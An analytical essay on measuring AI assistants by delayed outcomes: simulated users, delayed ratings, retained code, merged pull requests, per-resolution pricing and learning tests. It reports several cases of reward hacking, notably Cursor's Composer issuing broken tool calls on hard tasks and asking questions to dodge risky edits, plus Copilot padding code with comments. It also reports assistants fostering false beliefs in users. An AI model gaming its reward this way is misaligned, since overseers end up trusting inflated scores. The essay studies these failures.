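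### How far to trust a simulated user

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people and found that it chose the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, a simulator that agreed with the majority just 75% of the time would still match every one about once in eighteen tries. A majority vote also hides disagreement among users, and a simulator that predicts the typical shopper may be poor at predicting the unusual one who gets hurt.

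Partial hindsight also failed in a way that real delayed ratings would. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The judge saw only how the purchase turned out, which didn't reveal the omission. A real customer would also be satisfied with the dishwasher and would probably never hear about the cheaper one. Delayed ratings can show that advice worked, but they are much weaker evidence that it was the best advice available.

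The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current assistants. Simulated users have since improved. An eight-billion-parameter model in *OdysSim* (2026) matched much larger models on tests of imitating people but lagged on inferring what others think. The paper also found that training a simulator on another model's verdicts can reward superficial shortcuts instead of realistic behavior. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a reasonable-looking description of a user can lack what is needed to reproduce the user's behavior. It tests each description by simulating the conversation again and comparing it with the real one. A company could similarly have a simulator predict delayed ratings and check a few thousand of them against real ones.

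### What happened after a real delay

BITE collected ratings after a real delay, but only from eight people over two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of which were about homework. Of the 182, 71 received both an immediate rating and a later one, with a median of 48 hours between them.

Most changes were decreases, including 32 of 40 in trust, 20 of 23 in accuracy and all 29 in clarity. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five measures tested, one result at that level isn't strong evidence. Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory, which seems right.

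The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant was "100%" sure of what ChatGPT had said about a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. In both cases the change followed new information, as the theory behind hindsight ratings predicts.

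### When users never find out

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues, measures how often conversations have "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

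To study users' reactions, the team analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the period, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

They then looked at conversations that contained signs of actual harm. Thumbs-up rates were still above the baseline when users had come to hold false beliefs, but well below it when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. The December conversations help explain the gap. People who had sent an ex-partner a message that Claude drafted later said things like "I regretted it instantly". Most people who had adopted a conspiracy theory were still convinced, and some had ended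 relationships over it.

The low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, the split is what one would expect if delayed ratings work only when later events show users that they were wrong, as when an ex-partner blocks them. Someone who believes that their neighbors are spying on them may go on finding confirmation for months, and would probably rate the assistant's answer higher in the later survey than in the first. For errors like that, someone other than the user has to judge the answer.

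The study also shows that an average endorsement rate can easily miss rare harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm through actions in 0.018% of conversations and through false beliefs in 0.048%. At those rates, a random sample of 33,600 answers would contain about 6 cases of the first kind and 16 of the second. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if users returned to the same conversation to express it. A survey would reach some of the users who didn't, but only if it sampled personal conversations heavily.

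Anthropic's own training signal did not correct the problem either. The team wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt a model into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring one. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but a neutral signal can't be relied on to reduce such replies.

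### Memory, motives and privacy

People forget what they asked and which part of the answer they used, so the survey has to show them the exchange. Even then, one BITE participant found it hard to reflect on long back-and-forth discussions, where no single answer led to the decision.

Users' motives are harder to deal with. Someone who left a job on an assistant's advice has a strong reason to believe the advice was good. Others will blame sound advice for a bad result that was due to luck. A plan that works 80% of the time is better than one that works 60% of the time, but it still fails one user in five. Luck evens out between large groups in an A/B test. It causes more trouble when ratings are used as a reward signal, because people may punish a failure more than they reward a success. A model could then learn to give vague or cautious advice that cannot clearly fail. Asking "did it work?"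 before asking for a rating helps a little, and comparing the answers with a record of what happened helps more.

Asking users for ratings can also change the ratings they give. One BITE participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how often the assistant agreed with them, and they became more critical of it. A company can measure this effect by asking half of its sample only once, at the later date. Gebreegziabher and colleagues could not tell whether their participants' later ratings reflected better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

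BITE keeps a person's browsing history on their own computer. It asks to share only the part between the conversation and the related email, and only when that email arrives. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control over what they shared. A company that asks its questions inside the app doesn't need browsing history, but it still has to bring up an old conversation, which may be about an illness or a breakup and may appear on a shared phone. Leaving out sensitive topics would spare those users an unwelcome reminder, but it would also remove the conversations in which the Anthropic study found the most potential for harm.

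### Speed, and whether anyone trains on delayed ratings

A company could enroll users for a week, wait two weeks and allow another week for replies. Those four weeks would fit within the roughly ten weeks between OpenAI's major GPT-4o updates, while a three-month retention measurement would not. The process would still lengthen each launch, and testing several candidates one after another would take up most of the ten weeks. Because long-run data is hard to collect, amandango proposed asking users about their wellbeing after each interaction, but this brings back much of the problem with immediate ratings that a delay is meant to solve.

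A company that collected enough delayed ratings could train a reward model to predict them from the conversation alone, then use the model to score a new version immediately. Like the surrogates for month-3 retention, the model could fail on a version that behaves in new ways, so the company would still need some real delayed ratings to check it.

It isn't clear that any company uses delayed ratings. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, companies that train shopping chatbots on user feedback use immediate satisfaction, and they cited Amazon's Rufus. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) claims more broadly that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only immediate preferences, and proposes using long-term measures as constraints or rewards. Both describe published research, and a company could be using delayed ratings without announcing it.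 *Who's in Charge?* lists learning from long-term user outcomes among ideas worth investigating. That suggests Anthropic had not made it a standard part of training Claude by January 2026, though a list of future work is weak evidence of a company's internal practices.

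## Tracking results in software work: retained code and accepted changes

Delayed ratings depend on users noticing what happened and remembering it. Programmers leave a better record because most of them store code in a system that logs changes. A company that makes a coding assistant can often look up what happened to the assistant's work without asking users.

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and save their changes there in small bundles called commits. To add a change to the shared version, a programmer opens a pull request so that colleagues can review it. If they approve, someone merges the change into the shared code. A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one, and a release is a version packaged for people to install or use.

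### From accepted to used

| Measure | Typical delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion accepted | Seconds | Whether the programmer deletes it a minute later |
| Text kept | Minutes to months | Whether the text does anything useful |
| Tests passed | Minutes to hours | Anything the tests don't check |
| Change merged | Hours to weeks | Faults that reviewers miss |
| Change later reverted | Days to months | Faults that people patch or never trace |
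| Software released and used | Weeks to months | How much of the result the assistant caused |

Accepting suggested code is the software equivalent of a thumbs-up, but it's an imprecise measure. In usage reports for its coding assistant, Copilot, GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance even if the programmer never pastes the code, but doesn't count copying the same code with Ctrl+C.

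Tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. Their results are quick and fairly objective, which also makes them attractive for training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by deleting features from working codebases, asking the model to rebuild them, and rewarding it if the tests passed. As the model became more adept, this led to reward hacking, where the model found ways to earn the reward without doing the work as intended.

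### Counting what stays

The keep rate, or retained code, is

keep rate after t days = proposed lines still in the codebase after t days ÷ lines proposed

which is the same as

acceptance rate × share of accepted lines that survive t days.

Suppose two versions of an assistant each suggest 1,000 lines. The figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines accepted | 300 | 400 |
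| Lines kept at 30 days | 240 | 220 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 40% |
| Accepted lines that survive | 80% | 55% |
| Keep rate | 24% | 22% |

A company that looks only at acceptance would choose B, but B's users kept fewer lines and had to remove or replace 180 lines they had accepted, compared with 60 for A. That cleanup takes time, and the keep rate doesn't count it, so a company should also report the survival of accepted lines.

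The keep rate is a better measure than acceptance, but it needs more data. By the rule used above for delayed ratings, detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40% takes about 340 lines per version, while detecting a fall in the keep rate from 24% to 22% takes about 7,300. Both figures assume that lines are independent, but a programmer tends to keep or delete a whole suggestion at once, so the real numbers are higher.

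The choice of window also affects what the measure detects. After ten minutes, it mostly detects code that the programmer tried and threw away. After 30 days, it also detects code that failed in testing or that a colleague rewrote. After a year, much of the loss is unrelated to quality, because products change and people replace good code along with bad. Using two windows, such as one day and 30 days, would separate quick rejection from later repair, and 30 days still fits between major releases.

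Measuring retained code also requires a rule for what counts as the same line. If a programmer renames a variable or runs a tool that re-indents the file, an exact comparison would count every affected line as lost. Allowing for small edits fixes this, but it would also count a line as retained when a programmer had to fix a serious bug in it by changing one character.

### GitHub's move away from acceptance rate

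GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022 as an autocomplete tool that suggested code as programmers typed. Acceptance rate was a reasonable measure at the time. It correlated with developers' self-reported productivity more closely than the survival of accepted text did, although feeling productive is itself close to immediate approval.

According to *The road to better completions* (October 2025), GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor a high volume of short, simple suggestions. A model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only the closing bracket that the programmer was about to type. GitHub therefore began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters as well. Its new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If the number of suggestions stayed the same, retained characters per accepted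 suggestion rose by about 7%. GitHub did not say how long a character has to survive to count as retained.

Counting retained characters has its own weakness because it rewards length. An early version of the new model padded its suggestions with comments, notes in the code that the computer ignores. GitHub attributed this to reinforcement learning that had over-optimized for longer completions, and added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Programmers have little reason to delete comments, which can't break the code, so a count of retained characters would have scored the padding as an improvement.

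Besides using the count, GitHub runs candidate models on code with good test coverage, has a language model grade their suggestions, asks programmers and specialists in particular languages to try the models, and then runs an A/B test.

Although GitHub has changed its own evaluations, it still lists acceptance rate among the measures on the Copilot dashboard that customers see. The metric makes less sense for agents, which edit files directly instead of offering suggestions one at a time. GitHub's count of lines suggested excludes agent edits, while its count of lines added includes them, so dividing lines added by lines suggested could give an "acceptance rate" above 100%.

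GitHub's *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026) announced counts of merged pull requests created by Copilot's agent, and in July GitHub (2026) broke those counts down by repository. A merge is a better sign of success than an acceptance because a second person has usually looked at the change, though how much better depends on how carefully they looked.

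### What Cursor trains on

Cursor has gone further than GitHub in training on what users do. Its Tab model, which suggests edits as people type, learned from whether they accepted or rejected its suggestions. Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures describe the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions. That's a gain, but the figures don't show whether programmers kept the code they accepted.

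In 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, sets out a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and releases the result. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the training signal covers only the start of the period over which keep rate is measured.

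In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the method raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no baselines or margins of error. If the first figure is a relative change and, for example, 80% of edits stayed before, the gain is about 1.8 percentage points. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

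Composer learned to game the reward in two ways:

- To read a file or run a command, Composer issues a structured request known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the bad score.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

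Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

In both cases, the model raised its score by keeping hard tasks out of the calculation. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 80 of 100 requests, and 60 of the edits persist, for a rate of 75%. It then learns to ask a question instead of editing on 20 of the riskier requests. Now it makes 60 edits and 50 persist, so the rate rises to 83% even though users keep ten fewer edits. Dividing by all requests would show the decline, from 60% to 50%. But a good assistant should sometimes ask a question, so the share of all requests can't be the only target either.

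Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they complain when the model fails to do what they need. But Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring the model's edit rate, which had fallen steeply. Users are even less likely to complain about code that looks fine and fails months later.

Cursor also uses retained code to evaluate its harness, the instructions, tools and other software around the model. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define the "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. They don't publish the intervals or any results. They also have a language model read users' replies. Pasting in an error message is a reliable sign of failure. They treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, but that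 inference seems weaker, since a user who hasn't checked the code will also move on.

In one A/B test, Cursor used a more expensive model to summarize long conversations for the agent, but dropped the idea because the quality difference was negligible. A thumbs rating might have led to the same decision, but the test shows that outcome measures can save money as well as catch bad launches.

### More code, few more releases

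Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted AI coding tools between 2022 and 2025. They matched each with a developer who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents are tools such as Claude Code that write and edit files while the programmer supervises.

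| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Counting every generation of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%.

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its measured effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, raised them by about 23%. Both effects are much smaller than the agents' 109%, but the check is less reassuring for releases, where the measured gain is only 20%. The release figures also leave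 out developers who had made no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, and all the data come from public repositories.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step needs both the output of the step before and human effort, such as review. If output at one step grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next step grows by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

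Here θ is the weight on the earlier step's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can substitute for human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula once gives a multiplier of 1.54 for files. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output by only 59%.

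The model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. It also predicts too little growth in files, commits and pull requests for interactive agents, probably because agents help with those steps directly. As agents take over more steps, the gap between code and releases may narrow.

A company choosing between two versions of an assistant mainly needs to rank them correctly. In this model, more code never reduces releases, so if it counted lines it would pick the right version but greatly overestimate the benefit. In practice, even the ranking is uncertain. Users of OpenAI's Codex raised their commits by 94%, compared with 43% for users of GitHub's interactive agent, but neither group showed a detectable rise in releases. Different people chose each tool, which may explain part of the difference in commits.

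Counting releases isn't enough either, because people may not use the software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data exclude software that companies build for internal use.

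The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

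That rise includes the effects of everything that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and compared that change with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, but they warn that its exact size is uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random. They regard the result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because this one gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools.

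They found little sign that engineers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

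The company's metric counted the extra output but none of this. Meanwhile, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. None of the checks showed how much the added code accomplished.

### Why code stays

Code may be retained because it's good or because nobody has looked at it. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and reviewers reject half of the faulty changes they read. The merge rate is 95% if they read everything and 100% if they read nothing, so worse review raises the merge rate.

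At He's company, the merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. One reason for caution is that reverts lag behind merges. If a team merges 100 changes in one month and 200 in the next, and reverts 2% of its changes a month later, the second month shows 2 reverts against 200 merges, so the revert rate appears to be 1% instead of 2%.

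Thin review occurs at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a software company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." At a company with that rule, merge rates reflect only whether code passes automated checks.

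One remedy is to have engineers review a random sample of surviving code that no person has examined, as if it were new. With 200 samples and a fault rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four points. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 100 hours, which is practical as an occasional check on a measure that takes less work.

Differences between tasks can also make keep rates misleading. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Suppose an assistant has a keep rate of 60% on new projects and 30% on old ones, and 80% of its work is on new projects. Its average is 54%. A better version has keep rates of 62% and 33%, and people trust it with more of the old code, so its work splits evenly between the two. Its average falls to 47.5%, although it's better at both kinds of work.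 Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the new version changes what people ask for. The company has to compare versions within each kind of project, or weight both versions' results by the same mix of projects.

Cursor reported a similar pattern for its cloud agents in June 2026. Longer conversations were more likely to produce a pull request, but a smaller share of those pull requests merged (59% compared with 67%). The longer conversations still produced more merged work overall.

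Random assignment has another problem in software because colleagues share code. If one programmer has version A and a teammate has version B, the teammate's agent may rewrite the first programmer's code, which counts against A. Assigning whole teams to a version avoids most of this but leaves far fewer independent units to compare, so the test needs more customers or a longer run.

Measuring retained code also ignores maintenance. Every surviving line counts as a benefit, though someone has to understand it and work around it for as long as it stays. An assistant that solves a problem in 500 lines gets five times the credit of one that solves it in 100. The evidence on whether AI-written code is harder to maintain is mixed. He and colleagues cite research that found more rewriting and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes slower). They also cite a controlled experiment in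 which code written with AI's help was no harder for developers to extend later.

An assistant company could run a smaller experiment of this kind before a major release. It would have both versions build the same feature, then time other programmers as they make the same follow-up change to each result. The company should choose the change in advance and keep it out of training, since a model could otherwise learn to write code that is easy to extend only in that way.

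## Tracking results elsewhere: resolved problems, learning and completed tasks

Few uses of an assistant outside coding leave as good a record as a code repository. Customer service comes closest, because a business can log whether staff had to take over a conversation and whether the customer came back. Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service base their prices on these records.

### Paying per resolved conversation

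Intercom, Zendesk and Sierra all charge for the results their AI agents achieve, but they define a result differently. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an agent called Fin. Zendesk, a competitor, includes agents in its help-desk software. Sierra sells agents to large businesses and explains its charges in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

| | Fin | Zendesk | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
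| Price | $0.99 per resolution; a $49 monthly plan includes 50 | Quoted by its sales team | Negotiated with each client |
| What counts | The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more help | The customer asks for no more help, and a language model judges the request resolved | Criteria agreed in advance |
| Silence | Counts as a resolution after 24 hours | Triggers the language model's check after 72 hours | Depends on the agreed criteria |
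| Handoff to a person | Free, unless the business set up the handoff as the end of a procedure | Free | Free in most cases |

Suppose a business has 10,000 conversations in a month and 6,500 end without a human agent, but 1,300 of those customers return within seven days. If those 1,300 conversations still count as resolved, the resolution rate is 65% and the bill, at $1 per resolution, is $6,500. If they don't, the rate is 52% and the bill is $5,200.

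Intercom's rule falls between these two. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, however late. If 500 of the 1,300 do that and the other 800 phone or start a new chat, the bill is $6,000. Intercom can also charge a second time for the same problem if the customer starts a new chat.

Zendesk recently changed its reported rate in a way that could produce the same 13-point gap. It bills only for "verified" resolutions, which pass the language model's check. If the customer stopped replying but the conversation failed the check, Zendesk calls it "contained" and doesn't charge. Until May 18, 2026, the rate on a client's dashboard counted only verified resolutions. It now includes contained ones too, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). With 5,200 verified and 1,300 contained resolutions out of 10,000 conversations,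 the rate would rise from 52% to 65% while the bill stayed the same. Zendesk warned clients about the increase and recalculated up to two years of past results, but a manager who compares the new dashboard with an old slide will see an apparent improvement that comes from the new definition.

A customer's silence is the weakest of these signs that a problem was resolved. Intercom acknowledges that it charges a business $0.99 when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, describes a worse case, in which a customer asks for more help, the system asks for further details, and the customer gives up. Intercom still counts this as a resolution and charges for it. Zendesk's check is stricter, but its model reads only the text of the conversation. If the agent promised a refund within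 five days, the problem would look resolved whether or not the money arrived.

Sierra argues that charging for results aligns its incentives with its clients'. An Intercom manager makes a similar case in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, adding that clients can review the conversations Fin resolved. That protects the client, but the client's customer isn't a party to the contract. Sierra's examples of a valuable outcome include a "saved cancellation", which is a success for the client even if the customer was right to want to leave.

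The billing rules also create an incentive to answer too soon. If a customer goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question, Intercom earns nothing, but if the customer goes silent after Fin gives an answer, Intercom earns $0.99. Cursor's coding model had the opposite incentive and learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Intercom's documents don't suggest that it trains Fin on billed resolutions, but a company that did would probably end up with an agent that guesses instead of asking.

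A business can better track whether problems were resolved by counting any repeat contact from the same customer about the same problem within a week, whether by chat, email or phone. It also needs to call a random sample of the customers who didn't get back in touch, since some will have given up or gone to a competitor.

### Learning, measured without the assistant

A student who gets help with homework has a different problem from a customer who wants a refund. The homework may be perfect and the student may have learned nothing. To measure learning, researchers take the assistant away and give everyone a test:

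learning effect = average unaided score of students who had the assistant − average unaided score of students who didn't

The best-known example is a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools. As *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes it, about 1,000 students practiced math either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions largely removed the harm. A company that judged unrestricted access by practice scores would have considered it a success, even though it lowered exam scores.

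The gap has reappeared with newer and much better models. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 participants recruited online. Half or slightly more of them practiced with GPT-5, which was in a sidebar and already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

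| Share of final problems solved without AI | Practiced with AI | Practiced without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first row probably overstates the harm. The team dropped people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the AI helped weak participants reach that minimum. In the second experiment, the team used a pretest to decide whom to drop, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. Participants also had no financial reason to answer correctly. They took the test minutes after practicing, so the results don't show whether the harm lasts.

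Some longer studies also found that gains during practice didn't carry over. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who hadn't. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students in a mathematical proofs course who were randomly given earlier access to AI scored higher on homework but had no detectable advantage on the next exam.

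*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test right afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules during the first test, which may have inflated the first result, but none did during the second. Across 14 other studies, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of students' scores.

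One likely reason for the conflict is that AI didn't shorten study time in this experiment, where students with and without it spent about equally long on the task. When students can stop as soon as their homework is done, AI may let them study less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), that study followed 26,811 students over 30 months but didn't assign AI at random.

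How students use the assistant seems to matter too. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had practiced without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their pretest scores were similar. Contractor and Reyes collected stronger evidence from six experiments in which researchers steered learners toward different uses of the same tool, for instance by having it withhold answers. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six. For example, students who used Bastani's hint-based tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used the unrestricted version.

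An assistant company can copy that design by comparing two versions of its tutor on a later unaided test. By the rule used for delayed ratings, each version needs about 16/d² students, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting in standard deviations. For d = 0.18, that is roughly 500 students per version. At the $50 per student that Contractor and Reyes paid for attending both sessions, the test would cost $50,000. Two successive releases are likely to differ by much less. Detecting d = 0.05 would take 6,400 students per version and cost $640,000, so the test is suitable for a redesigned tutor but not for every release.

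Asking students how much they learned takes far less work than testing them, but their answers can be too high or too low. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI scored higher but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI help and then played a round without it. After that round, they rated their success higher than people who had never had help, but they had not played significantly better.

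Unaided tests also make sense only for skills that people want or need to keep. Someone who asks an assistant to convert a recipe from cups to grams loses nothing by not learning how. Doctors are a harder case. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over that time, but measuring only how well doctors perform with AI would not detect such a decline.

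### Inferring whether the task succeeded

Most people use a general assistant to get something specific, such as a letter, a formula or an explanation, rather than to study a subject or resolve a support ticket. A company can use a language model to judge from each conversation whether the user got what they wanted, then report the share of successful conversations.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer standard questions about a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million transcripts from businesses that use Claude through their own software. One question was whether Claude had completed the task. By this measure, it succeeded at 66% of tasks that need a college degree and 70% of those that need less than a high school education.

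These figures depend heavily on which tasks people choose to bring. METR, an organization that tests AI models on tasks of known length, found that the main model in Anthropic's sample succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In Anthropic's data, the model reached the same success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours in business transcripts and 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic notes that users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they bring tasks they expect to work. As with retained code, a company therefore has to compare versions on the same mix of tasks.

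The judge also makes mistakes, and a company needs to know how many. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge passes, and b the share of real failures that it also passes. Then

measured success rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the true success rate is 70% and that the judge passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures. The measured rate is then 78.5%. If a new version is no more successful but writes more convincingly, so that the judge passes 60% of its failures, the measured rate rises to 84.5%. A company that corrected this figure using the judge's old error rates would conclude that true success had risen from 70% to 81%.

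To avoid this, the company has to estimate a and b separately for each version, using conversations whose real outcome it knows. It can learn those outcomes by contacting users later, checking business records, or having people redo the task and check the answer. Estimating b to within about seven points takes about 200 known failures. If 30% of conversations fail, the company has to check about 670 of them, which takes around 330 hours at half an hour each. Using another company's model as the judge also helps, since a model that used a wrong tax rule to write an answer will probably use the same rule to grade it.

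Anthropic says its measures are "directionally accurate" compared with outside benchmarks. That may be enough for studying broad trends in the economy, but it isn't enough for choosing between two versions whose success rates differ by one or two points.

Companies can also ask users directly whether they finished what they came to do. This works for results that users can see at once, such as whether a spreadsheet formula runs, but it's less reliable for anything they have to estimate. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The question is still useful for checking the model judge, because the best conversations to examine by hand are those that the model passed and the user called a failure.

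### Advice, open questions and creative work

Some tasks have no result that anyone could check, even with unlimited time. If someone asks whether to leave their husband and then leaves, nobody can observe the life in which they stayed. Randomized trials can measure the average effect of advice, but they can't show whether one person's answer was right. The advice may also change what the person wants, so it's unclear whether to judge it by their old goals or their new ones.

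Open questions, such as whether it's wrong to eat meat, have several defensible answers, and a good reply may leave the user less certain. A story can please its author and bore everyone else. People can grade creative work, but it takes effort. Contractor and Reyes recruited 309 people with graduate degrees to score short student essays on technical subjects, and three or four graders read each essay.

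Outcome metrics therefore cover only part of what an assistant does. According to the Anthropic report, 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding and among the easiest to check. Suppose a company measures only that third. A new version raises the success rate there by six points, but a careful reader would score the other two-thirds four points lower. The company's metric rises by six points, while the average over all conversations falls by about 0.7.

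This won't always happen. Many improvements help everywhere, and a model that reasons better about code may well reason better about a divorce. The risk grows when a company trains on the checkable results, because the training then rewards nothing else. An agent rewarded for closing tickets learns to give quick answers after which customers stop replying, and it could carry that habit into other conversations. If applied to someone who wrote about a death in the family, Intercom's 24-hour rule would count their silence as a resolution.

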